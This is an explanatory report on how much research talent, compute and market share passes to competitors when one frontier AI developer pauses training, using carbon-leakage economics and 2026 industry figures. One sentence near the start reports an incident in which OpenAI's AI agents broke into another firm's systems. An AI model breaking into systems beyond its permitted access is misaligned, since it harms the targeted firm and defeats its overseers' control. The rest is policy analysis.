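# When one AI developer slows down: how much talent, compute and market share passes to others, and how much total progress falls

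## What leakage means when an AI developer slows down

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the good attempts. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wanted time to tighten its safeguards after the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", in which its AI agents broke into another firm's systems, and after early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might be dangerously good at hacking. Astra's training run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which developers train their models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

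When a run like that stops, the researchers who designed it need other work, the chips cost money even when idle, and customers who wanted a better model may buy one from a competitor. If competitors pick up some of these people, chips and customers, they may advance faster than they otherwise would have. Total AI progress then falls by less than the slowing developer gave up, and the difference made by competitors is called leakage. Nobody has measured leakage for frontier AI, meaning the few developers whose models are at or near the best in the world. There are real figures for some of its components, such as spending and contracts, and there are economic models that use assumed numbers.

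### How a developer turns money into models

A frontier developer's two main inputs are researchers and research compute, meaning the chips and data-centre time used to develop stronger models. Researchers test ideas in many smaller experiments and put the ones that work into a large final run. The experiments cost more than the final run, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. So a company that stops one run, even its biggest, stops only part of its research.

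Developers earn money from the finished model through inference, which means running it to answer customers' requests. That revenue, together with money from investors, buys more researchers and compute for the next model. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had $16.3 billion of revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that compute spending, $2.4 billion went on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese developer, also spent more on research compute than on inference. In the first nine months of 2025 it spent $142 million on research compute, $48 million on staff and $38 million on inference, by Epoch AI's count.

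Investors have so far given Anthropic far more money than customers have. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion of cash and short-term investments, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Even so, the company needs its revenue to keep growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the hardware, more than twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. Anthropic also gets money from competitors and pays them. Amazon and Google compete with it, but they also own stakes in it, sell it compute and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

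Researchers and compute are much less useful apart than together. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run code), was using more than $600 of inference a day. A researcher who changes employers needs the new employer to provide that compute. Researchers can also move faster than compute can be added. They can resign within weeks, whereas Anthropic attributes part of its recent growth to compute it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. A loss of customers today would therefore reduce the next round of chip purchases more than this month's experiments.

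### The leakage rate

The term comes from climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in its IPCC (2007) assessment, defined carbon leakage as the rise in CO2 emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. It gave two main mechanisms. Climate rules raise fuel prices at home, and factories move to places with weaker rules. Or the countries that act burn less fuel, which lowers its world price, and everyone else burns more. Both have rough counterparts in AI, where researchers can change employers and a developer that buys fewer chips leaves more of them for others. A version of the ratio for a single industry, which CEESE's *Carbon leakage* takes from the International Energy Agency, is the nearest to what frontier AI needs:

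leakage rate = (progress competitors gain because one developer slows) ÷ (progress that developer gives up)

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives up 10 units of progress and its competitors gain 4 as a result. The leakage rate is 0.4, and total progress falls by 6. If the developer gives up G and the leakage rate is L, total progress falls by G × (1 − L), as long as the progress of different companies adds up without overlap. Deciding what to count as a unit of progress is difficult.

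At a rate of 0, competitors gain nothing and total progress falls by the full 10 units. At 1, competitors make up the whole loss, so the slowdown changes who makes the progress but not how much is made. Below 0, competitors slow down as well. If they lose 2 units because the developer held back, the rate is −0.2 and the total falls by 12. This could happen because followers learn less when the leader stops producing new results, or because they feel less pressure to race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled laboratories racing for a commercial prize and found that when one held back, its rivals also slowed, but by less. He adds that a different prize could change their response. The rate could in principle also exceed 1, for instance if a company's former researchers did better work at their new employers than they would have at the old one.

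Climate writers also discuss helpful spillovers. UN-REDD's *Leakage*, a glossary entry about forests, calls leakage "positive" when people outside a project copy its good practices, but the same kind of effect is negative in the ratio above.

A separate quantity, input leakage, is the share of the slowing developer's former researchers or compute that competitors take up. If competitors hire half of the researchers who worked on a stopped project, input leakage for researchers is 0.5. The leakage rate could still be well below 0.5, because those researchers may have to wait for chips or may work on products instead of research.

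### What different slowdowns release

Competitors can gain only what the slowing developer gives up. Staff and chips that it keeps, whether idle or moved to other work, are retained inputs, and OpenAI retained most of its inputs during its pause. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued throughout. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on August 28 while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of a new base model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data) by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. A competitor can't train on chips that another company is still renting, so for a pause of a few weeks, input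 leakage in chips and people is probably close to zero. Leakage is more likely to happen through customers. Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

Withholding a finished model differs from slowing development because the research is already done. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI doing some of both, with slower development and more testing before any release. A developer can still use a withheld model to write code and run experiments, so it loses sales but perhaps very little progress. If so, the leakage rate is very sensitive to small changes, because even a small gain by competitors is large relative to the progress given up.

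A developer can also move staff and compute to safety work. Whether this slows progress depends on where the compute comes from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) analyzes this question for a single laboratory. If the compute comes from capability research (the work of making models stronger), stronger models arrive later. If it comes from serving customers, new capabilities arrive when they would have anyway, and customers get less. Then the developer has given up no progress yet, so the leakage ratio has a denominator of zero, even if annoyed customers leave and their money later pays for a competitor's research. Some diversion to safety is already routine. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors.

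When a developer buys less capacity for the future, it frees chips for others, but slowly. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon large minimum payments whether it uses the capacity or not, so it could cut back mostly by not signing new contracts. The main exception in Tom's Hardware's list is a deal with SpaceXAI worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027. SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, so those chips would go back to a competitor. Other chips might go to companies that do no frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute, with much of the rest going to uses such as cloud services and recommender systems.

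The extreme case is a developer that leaves the field. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If it closed, all of them would need new jobs, all of its customers would need a new supplier, and its landlords would need new tenants. The idea that one company's restraint achieves nothing fits this case best, but the 2026 pauses were far less extreme.

### Competitors who carry on, and work that two laboratories both do

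Much of the public worry about slowing down is about losing competitive position. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts think a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated.

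Losing ground to competitors harms the company that slows down, but it isn't leakage. Suppose a follower is six months behind and the leader stops for six months. The follower draws level by doing what it would have done anyway. The pause has improved its ranking but nothing else, so the leakage rate is 0. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a country that continues while the leading country has paused, and in one of its cases the follower catches up in 9.1 months. That figure describes how long a lead lasts, not how much leakage occurs. Measuring leakage requires comparing what competitors did during the slowdown with what they would have done without it. The IPCC's later definition of carbon leakage, which IPBES reproduces for *leakage effect*, includes this comparison. It takes the reduction "relative to a baseline" and requires that the increase elsewhere result from "induced changes".

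Duplicated research causes the opposite mistake, because total progress can fall by less than the slowing developer's own output even with no leakage. Suppose two laboratories each make 10 discoveries a year and 6 of those are the same, so together they make 14 distinct discoveries. If one laboratory stops and the other carries on exactly as before, the total falls from 14 to 10. The first laboratory gave up 10 discoveries and the total fell by only 4, which looks like a leakage rate of 0.6. But the competitor was already making the other 6 discoveries. The true rate is 0, because no researchers, chips or customers moved to the competitor and it did not speed up.

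Outsiders can't easily tell how much frontier research is duplicated in this way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to growth in training compute. It also finds that improvements common to all developers made compute 7.5 times as efficient over its sample period, while developers' own techniques made the compute they needed to reach a given capability differ by a factor of up to 61. Differences this large could mean that laboratories do very different work or that they spend a lot of time rediscovering one another's secrets, and efficiency figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

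### Three meanings of total progress

"Total frontier progress" can mean the capability of the best model, the sum of all developers' research, or the date at which a given capability first exists anywhere. People switch between these meanings, but the answers soon differ depending on which one they use.

Suppose a leader has one follower six months behind, both move at the same steady pace, and the leader stops for a year. The best model in the world stays the same for six months, until the follower catches up, and then improves again. Every later capability arrives six months late, and total research falls by the leader's full year of work. Leakage is 0 on all three measures because the follower never changed its pace, yet the delay is only half as long as the leader's pause.

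If a much weaker third company then hires some of the leader's idle researchers, total research goes up, so by that measure there is leakage. The best model and the arrival dates don't change unless the third company gets to the front, which it may never do. These hires may matter little to someone worried about when a dangerous capability first appears, but they should matter a good deal to someone worried about how many companies can build such a system. The IPCC had a similar reservation about its own ratio, calling it a "simple indicator" that does not cover the full range of effects.

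Even without competitors, a slowdown in research also delays milestones less than proportionally. Gan models the time between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his scenario, this takes 18 months if half of all compute goes to capability research and 22.1 months if a quarter does. Halving the research share adds only about four months, for two reasons. The pace of research in the model rises with the square root of compute, so half the compute still gives about 71% of the pace. The stock of chips also doubles every six months regardless, so a slower developer reaches the later stages with more hardware than it would otherwise have had. Gan assumed these growth rates for illustration and did not estimate them for any real laboratory.

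## How a shift of inputs changes total progress

How much competitors gain from one developer's slowdown depends on how many of its chips and staff they take up and how much progress they make with them. Economists have a standard way to estimate how much they take up, and climate researchers have tested similar reasoning on carbon emissions. The resulting progress is less certain because it depends on how quickly the returns to extra compute and researchers diminish.

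### How much of a released input competitors take up

Suppose a developer that buys a share s of all AI chips cuts its purchases a little. Sellers have chips left over, so they lower the price. Competitors then buy more, but sellers also supply less, because some chips are no longer worth making. Only the extra chips that competitors buy count as take-up.

Two elasticities measure these responses. The supply elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which sellers cut supply when the price falls by 1%. Competitors' demand elasticity, η, is the percentage by which they increase their purchases. Competitors buy a share 1 − s of the market, so a 1% fall in price raises their purchases by η(1 − s) percent of the market and lowers supply by σ percent. The price stops falling once these two amounts add up to the developer's cut. Competitors' part of the adjustment is therefore:

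take-up share = η(1 − s) ÷ (σ + η(1 − s))

Suppose a developer has a quarter of the market (s = 0.25), competitors' elasticity of demand is η = 1 and sellers' elasticity of supply is σ = 0.5. If the developer cuts its purchases by an amount equal to 10% of the market, the price falls by 8%. Competitors buy extra chips equal to 6% of the market and sellers supply 4% less, so competitors take up 60% of the cut. Take-up would be 100% if sellers couldn't change supply (σ = 0) and 27% if they responded strongly (σ = 2). These elasticities are illustrative. The formula is exact only for small cuts, but it is fairly accurate for large ones. If the same developer stops buying altogether and σ is 0.5, take-up is 63% instead of 60%.

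Sellers usually respond more when they have longer to adjust. Within a month their stock is fixed, so σ is close to 0 and other buyers can absorb nearly everything. Over several years sellers can cancel expansion plans, so other buyers absorb less. The same reasoning applies to researchers, whose numbers change slowly, although some would leave the field if pay dropped.

"Competitors" in the formula means everyone else who buys the input. If half of that demand comes from companies that do no frontier research but respond to prices the same way, frontier competitors take up 30% in the main example instead of 60%.

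The formula also assumes that prices adjust until buyers want as much as sellers have. Sometimes sellers keep the price below that level and ration supply through waiting lists or allocations to favoured customers. A released chip then goes to the next buyer in the queue at the same price. Sellers have no reason to produce less, so take-up is 100% whatever the elasticities, until the queue runs out. The seller chooses the next buyer, so the chip may go to the strongest competitor or to a non-competitor such as a bank.

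### What happened with carbon

Cheaper fuel is one of the main causes of carbon leakage, and it works much like cheaper chips. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) pooled 310 estimates of the leakage rate from 25 modelling studies from 2004 to 2012. The estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. When the modelled countries also charged imports for their carbon content, the range was −5% to 15%, with a mean of 6%.

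Leakage was lower when more countries took part. In Branger and Quirion's statistical analysis, the leakage rate fell by about 7 percentage points when the group grew from Europe alone, with 15% of world emissions, to a group with 71%. The take-up formula has the same property, because a larger s leaves fewer buyers outside. Leakage was also higher in models where buyers switched more readily between domestic and foreign goods. Branger and Quirion describe the supply elasticity of fossil fuels, the counterpart of σ, as a decisive factor, but left it out of their analysis because most studies didn't report it.

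All of these figures are model results, and they vary a lot with the choice of model. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed a different set of 25 modelling studies and found leakage rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Models that simulate the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models in that sample, but about 6 points higher in Branger and Quirion's. Since even the direction of this difference varies between the two reviews, their average rates are a poor guide to leakage in another industry.

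Studies of actual outcomes have mostly looked at the EU emissions trading system, which began in 2005 and makes many power stations and factories pay for the carbon they emit. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, used emissions that 1,122 multinationals had reported by region for 2007 to 2014. The system covered 261 of these companies. If the system had pushed emissions abroad, the European share of each company's emissions should have fallen faster in those 261 than in the rest. The authors found no sign of this and ruled out a leakage rate above 14%. The regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe, which is negative leakage, possibly because a company that develops cleaner technology for its European plants can use it everywhere.

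This is good evidence about whether companies move dirty production between their own sites. It is weaker evidence about shifts to competitors, which are what matter for frontier AI, because these data would not show leakage if a European cement maker lost customers to a separate Turkish firm. However, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise work by Naegele and Zaklan, whose study of trade found that the system did not increase net imports, whether measured by value or by carbon content.

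Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, found that emissions at multinationals' African sites rose by more than 2% for each standard deviation of extra exposure to European carbon prices. They tracked more than 1,500 multinationals with almost 16,000 African subsidiaries from 2010 to 2019, and estimated local emissions from maps of emissions around each site. They measured each company's exposure by where it had held its assets before 2010. In a simpler comparison, emissions around French-owned sites rose about 2.4% more than around German-owned ones after France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany didn't.

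The two studies may both be right. Känzig and colleagues chose industries that are prone to leakage, included national carbon taxes and followed companies for five more years. Their 2% is the rise in emissions at African sites, not a leakage rate. But they found that exposed companies invested less in Europe while their worldwide investment hardly changed, so some activity probably moved.

Chen and colleagues also found the clearest leakage in actual outcomes in investment. Pooling the studies they judged most reliable, they found no significant effect on international trade (estimate 3%, 95% confidence interval −3% to 9%) or on emissions transferred within companies. They did find a significant increase in investment outside the regulated area, which appeared in Chinese pilot schemes within about three years, although permits there cost only about $5 a tonne. In Germany, Koch and Basse Mama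 found that the extra foreign investment came mostly from a small group of companies with little heavy equipment to leave behind, according to a summary by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues.

Leakage is probably higher in frontier AI than in cement. Carbon permits were cheap for much of this period and the EU gave many of them away, so most factories kept running. A developer that halts a large training run changes its behaviour much more abruptly. The pattern in investment still seems relevant, though. A competitor is more likely to gain investment and supplies for the next data centre than to gain the machines that the slowing developer already rents.

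### Why progress shifts less than inputs

The progress a chip adds depends on which laboratory uses it, whereas a tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Suppose three laboratories each have 100 units of research compute, and a laboratory's yearly progress equals the square root of its compute. Gan made the same square-root assumption in his model of a single laboratory. Each laboratory then makes 10 units of progress a year, for a total of 30. One stops, and its two competitors take up 60 of its 100 units of compute, 30 each.

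| | All three running | One stops, no take-up | One stops, competitors take up 60 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate laboratories | 30 | 20 (−33%) | 22.8 (−24%) |
| Fastest laboratory | 10 | 10 (no change) | 11.4 (+14%) |
| All compute and ideas pooled | 17.3 | 14.1 (−18%) | 16.1 (−7%) |

Input leakage is 60%, but the leakage rate is only 28%, because competitors gain 2.8 units of progress and the stopped laboratory gave up 10. The leakage rate is lower than input leakage because of diminishing returns. The stopped laboratory got an average of 0.1 units of progress from each unit of compute, including its first and most valuable experiments. Its competitors had already run their own best experiments, so they get less than half as much from each unit they add. The leakage rate would equal input leakage if progress rose in proportion to compute, and would be about 14% if progress rose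 with the fourth root of compute.

When the laboratory only slightly reduces its research, the leakage rate is close to the share of the released compute that competitors take up. If it gives up 10 of its 100 units and competitors take up 6, the leakage rate is 58%, because the laboratory drops its least valuable experiments and competitors use the compute for experiments that are about equally valuable. If it gives up half of its compute and competitors take up the same share, the rate is 49%. A partial slowdown therefore has a higher leakage rate than a full stop with the same take-up, although it releases less compute.

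Total progress can also fall while the frontier moves faster. In the example, the total drops by 24% and the fastest laboratory speeds up by 14%. If one competitor takes all 60 units, the fastest laboratory speeds up by 26%, and the leakage rate falls slightly, also to 26%. Who gets the compute therefore matters to anyone worried about the date of the first dangerous system, even if the total take-up is the same.

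The bottom row of the table shows the case where the laboratories share every idea and pool all their compute. Stopping one of them then reduces progress by 18% without take-up and by about 7% with it. Competitors' extra compute offsets 62% of the loss, compared with 28% when the laboratories work separately, because in a common pool it doesn't matter which laboratory owns a chip. Real laboratories are somewhere in between, since they publish some ideas and keep others secret.

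The example is arithmetic, not an estimate. It assumes that competitors get the compute at once, have the staff to use it, and don't change their own effort, whereas in Gan's racing model competitors slowed a little.

### What is known about the value of each input

The oldest relevant evidence is a survey from autumn 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. One set of questions asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms (the methods by which developers train models). Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most and that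 halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least, but the differences were modest.

On a simple reading, this suggests that competitors gain more from a slowing developer's chips than from its staff, and gain most from both together. A careful forecaster might not rely on this, because Grace and colleagues received so many answers of exactly 0% and exactly 100% that they suspected some respondents had misunderstood the question. The inputs also overlap, because researchers produce the algorithms. And the question was about halving an input for the whole field, so there were no competitors to take up the other half.

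*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* analyzes 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. A developer's "secret sauce" is how far its models consistently outperform what their compute and release date would predict. Across all models, compute explained 32% of the differences in scores and the developer's identity explained 14%. Compute mattered far more at the frontier, where it accounted for 77% of the best early model's performance and 88% of the best late model's.

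A one-off transfer of compute adds rather little progress, even though compute can explain most of the progress over two years. Compute's share is so high partly because the top models' training compute grew about 5,000-fold during that period, and no competitor will gain anything like that from one developer's slowdown. By the study's estimate, a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. For a model that scores 50%, 30% more compute would therefore add about two percentage points.

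Leakage depends partly on whether chips move to a laboratory that uses them better or worse than the one that stopped. If the two competitors in the three-laboratory example needed four times as much compute as the stopped laboratory to get the same result, the leakage rate would fall from 28% to 14%. If they needed only a quarter as much, it would rise to 56%.

The 61-fold spread in efficiency makes such gaps look plausible, but it compares only Microsoft with a group of small developers. DeepSeek's advantage over the same group is just 2.3 times. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the margin of error is almost as large as the estimated advantage, so the data can't show that they use compute better than small developers do. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold between models from the same developer, even excluding the most and least efficient tenth. How a laboratory uses extra chips may therefore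 matter as much as which laboratory has them.

The data in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* have other gaps. They leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The compute figures for several closed models are outside guesses, although the main pattern holds without them. The data include the compute used to train each released model but not the compute used for the experiments behind it. A competitor that used extra chips for experiments would improve its later models, but that improvement would appear in the data as the result of better techniques.

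Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include experiments explicitly. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In their model it depends on training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments that use compute E:

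rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how strongly additional compute speeds up the search for ideas, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. After an adjustment period, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute also grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. If the model also includes researchers, whose numbers keep growing as before, the same halving reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

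This result is about growth. If leakage gives a competitor another laboratory's chips, its progress eventually returns to the old pace unless its stock of compute also grows faster afterwards. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1% more training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45% with the same algorithms. For the value of experiments and researchers, they use earlier estimates for OpenAI, in which research labour has about twice the weight of compute in improving algorithms. These figures imply that if a competitor gains 30% more of an input and keeps it, its time horizon eventually lengthens by about 8% with extra researchers alone, 17% with extra compute alone, and 26% with both. Extra compute has a larger effect than extra researchers, despite its lower weight in research, because the competitor also uses it to train the final model.

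At a seven-month doubling time, a 26% longer horizon is a one-time gain of about ten weeks. The three-laboratory example instead treated extra compute as a permanent increase in speed, which gives very different results for a long stop. Suppose one of three equal laboratories stops completely, each competitor gains 30% more compute and staff, and progress is the number of times each laboratory's horizon doubles. Once the competitors have received the full one-time gain, the leakage rate is about 39% if the stop has lasted a year and 20% if it has lasted two. The rate falls because the stopped laboratory loses more progress every month while its competitors' gain stays the same.

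A lasting change in how fast compute grows has much larger effects. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, to project that agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. So if one developer's slowdown led investors to increase competitors' funding at a faster rate year after year, that could matter more than any transfer of existing chips.

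The evidence behind these estimates is limited. The test of the link between compute and time horizon compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods at each size. The relationship was close to what was expected but levelled off somewhat among the largest models, so extra compute may help less at the frontier. Compute, staff and funding also grew together for years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

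The model's most contestable assumption is that research can't speed up much without more compute. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress no longer depends on adding chips. Even without such a singularity, AI agents that do research turn compute into labour, so a competitor that takes up chips also gains some research labour and could benefit more than these figures imply.

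## Researchers who move to other laboratories

Unlike rented chips, staff can leave a slowing developer without its consent. How many would leave during a pause depends on how the pause affects their work and their shares, and on who else wants to hire them.

### From a stopped project to a resignation

Researchers usually leave because their project can't continue, which can happen even at a company that isn't slowing down. In February 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* reported that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to senior executives for computing credits, and over several months those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who had led the work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new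 data. According to people close to him, management refused his requests for more compute and staff. He left in January after seven years.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disputed this account and said long-term research still got most of the company's compute. The article relies on ten current and former employees and names three people who left over the change. One of them, Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, joined Anthropic. Blocking people's work can drive out senior staff, but three cases are too few to show how often this happens. Frontier progress may not have slowed, because OpenAI was moving resources to its main models.

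Three more leaders left OpenAI on a single day in April 2026, while the company was cutting back side projects and folding its science initiative into other teams. Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) warns against a single explanation for the departures. One of the three, Srinivas Narayanan, said he wanted to spend time with his parents.

A pause can also increase or reduce the compute available to each remaining researcher. If a developer stops one large training run and keeps the chips, it can give more of them to smaller experiments. If it buys fewer chips for several years, its researchers have less compute. This matters because top researchers say they care about compute, influence over what the company builds and freedom to pursue their own approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

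A pause can also weaken the financial incentive to stay. Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares that vest gradually, and researchers who leave usually lose the unvested ones. If a researcher has $4 million of unvested shares and a pause lowers their expected value by a quarter, a competitor can offer $1 million less to compensate for the loss. Some researchers also expect AI systems to take over more of their work, and think their skills will command a premium for only a few more years. A year's pause would be expensive for them even if the share price did not fall.

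Researchers who believe the company is right to slow down may stay for less money than a competitor offers. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that new recruits are coming for the money. Those recruits would presumably be among the first to leave. But a frustrated researcher without an outside offer can only wait, start a company or leave the field.

### Capability and safety staff may react in opposite ways

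A halt in training takes away much of the work capability researchers came to do, but it may give safety researchers the time they have been asking for. When Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very powerful AI, resigned in May 2024, he complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. He then joined Anthropic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that researchers who want to help shape AI safety might hesitate to join Meta, according to ITPro's *Does Meta know where it's going with AI?*. Hassabis had an interest in saying this about a competitor, but Leike's move is also consistent with safety researchers choosing employers partly by how they treat safety.

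A slowing developer might therefore lose capability staff to faster competitors and attract safety staff from them. This would leave the competitors with more people making models stronger and fewer making them safer, which could be worse than the leakage rate alone suggests.

A researcher's job is only a rough guide to their views. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI, worked on pre-training at Anthropic. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving rather than contribute to a race between the two companies, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. He wanted more coordination between laboratories and suggested a possible temporary halt to the most powerful models. A longer pause might have persuaded him to stay.

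### What holds people back

Unvested shares are probably the largest barrier to moving, and companies adjust them to keep staff. OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. It also lets new employees' stock options vest sooner, which makes OpenAI more attractive to join but means those employees lose less if they quit later. Meta's grants, by contrast, may take longer than the usual four years to vest, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, so its recruits may lose more by leaving early.

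The law delays moves between laboratories more in Britain than in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. California voids nearly all non-compete clauses, which temporarily bar former employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher there can change laboratories within days. British courts enforce these clauses if they consider them reasonable, and senior staff often have to give months of notice. DeepMind's researchers in London may therefore have to wait before joining a competitor, and by then some of what they know will be out of date.

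Visas slow some researchers' moves and influence where they go. Foreign researchers in the United States often depend on an employer's sponsorship, which a large laboratory can arrange routinely. Joining a new start-up or taking a year off is harder to reconcile with the visa, which probably pushes some leavers towards established competitors. Moving to another country is harder than moving within one.

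### The threat to join Microsoft and Meta's hiring campaign

No frontier developer has come closer to losing all its staff than OpenAI did in November 2023, after its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reversed its decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other companies also tried to recruit them, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay.

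Microsoft could make its offer quickly because it had money and lawyers ready. By Saturday evening it had the papers for a new subsidiary and estimated that taking over the team would cost about $25 billion, including unvested equity, according to court documents reported by GeekWire. That is roughly $32 million per employee. Helen Toner, one of the board members who voted to remove Altman, later testified that the offer made employees' threat to leave much more credible, according to California Insider. The board gave in after five days and Altman returned. Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, had resigned on the Friday but is now OpenAI's chief scientist.

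The episode shows that unvested shares and loyalty to an employer don't prevent a mass exit if one company will hire everyone. It also suggests that staff could stop a slowdown before any of them moved, because a board that expects to lose all its staff may abandon the plan. But the staff were defending Altman, not objecting to a pause, and signing a letter is easier than changing jobs. Microsoft was also unusually well placed to hire them because it already supplied OpenAI's compute. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that it had diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams to do so, GeekWire reported. Few other companies could have offered jobs, money and the right machines. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026), so matching its employees' shares would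 now cost far more.

Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign shows how many people a company can attract with very large offers when no developer has slowed down. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached researchers at other laboratories directly, and some offers reached $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. By mid-August Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers. More than 20 came from OpenAI, at least 13 from Google, three each from Apple and xAI, and two from Anthropic, according to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*. Meta then froze hiring in its new AI division unless the division's head personally approved the hire.

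Gizmodo reported that at least eight people left that division within about two months, although some were longtime Meta employees rather than new recruits. According to The Decoder (2025), Meta said that one of the early leavers, Ethan Knight, had belonged to its core research group and that two others had not.

Fifty people is a small number for such an expensive campaign. A pause might make recruiting easier than it was for Meta, which was trying to attract people whose projects were going well. Still, a competitor would need to hire several times as many people as Meta to take a large part of a slowing laboratory's staff within a few months.

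### How many researchers move in normal times

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the best recent figures. They come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports older figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which show what share of employees who joined between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later.

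| Developer | Researchers hired per leaver (Zeki Data) | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

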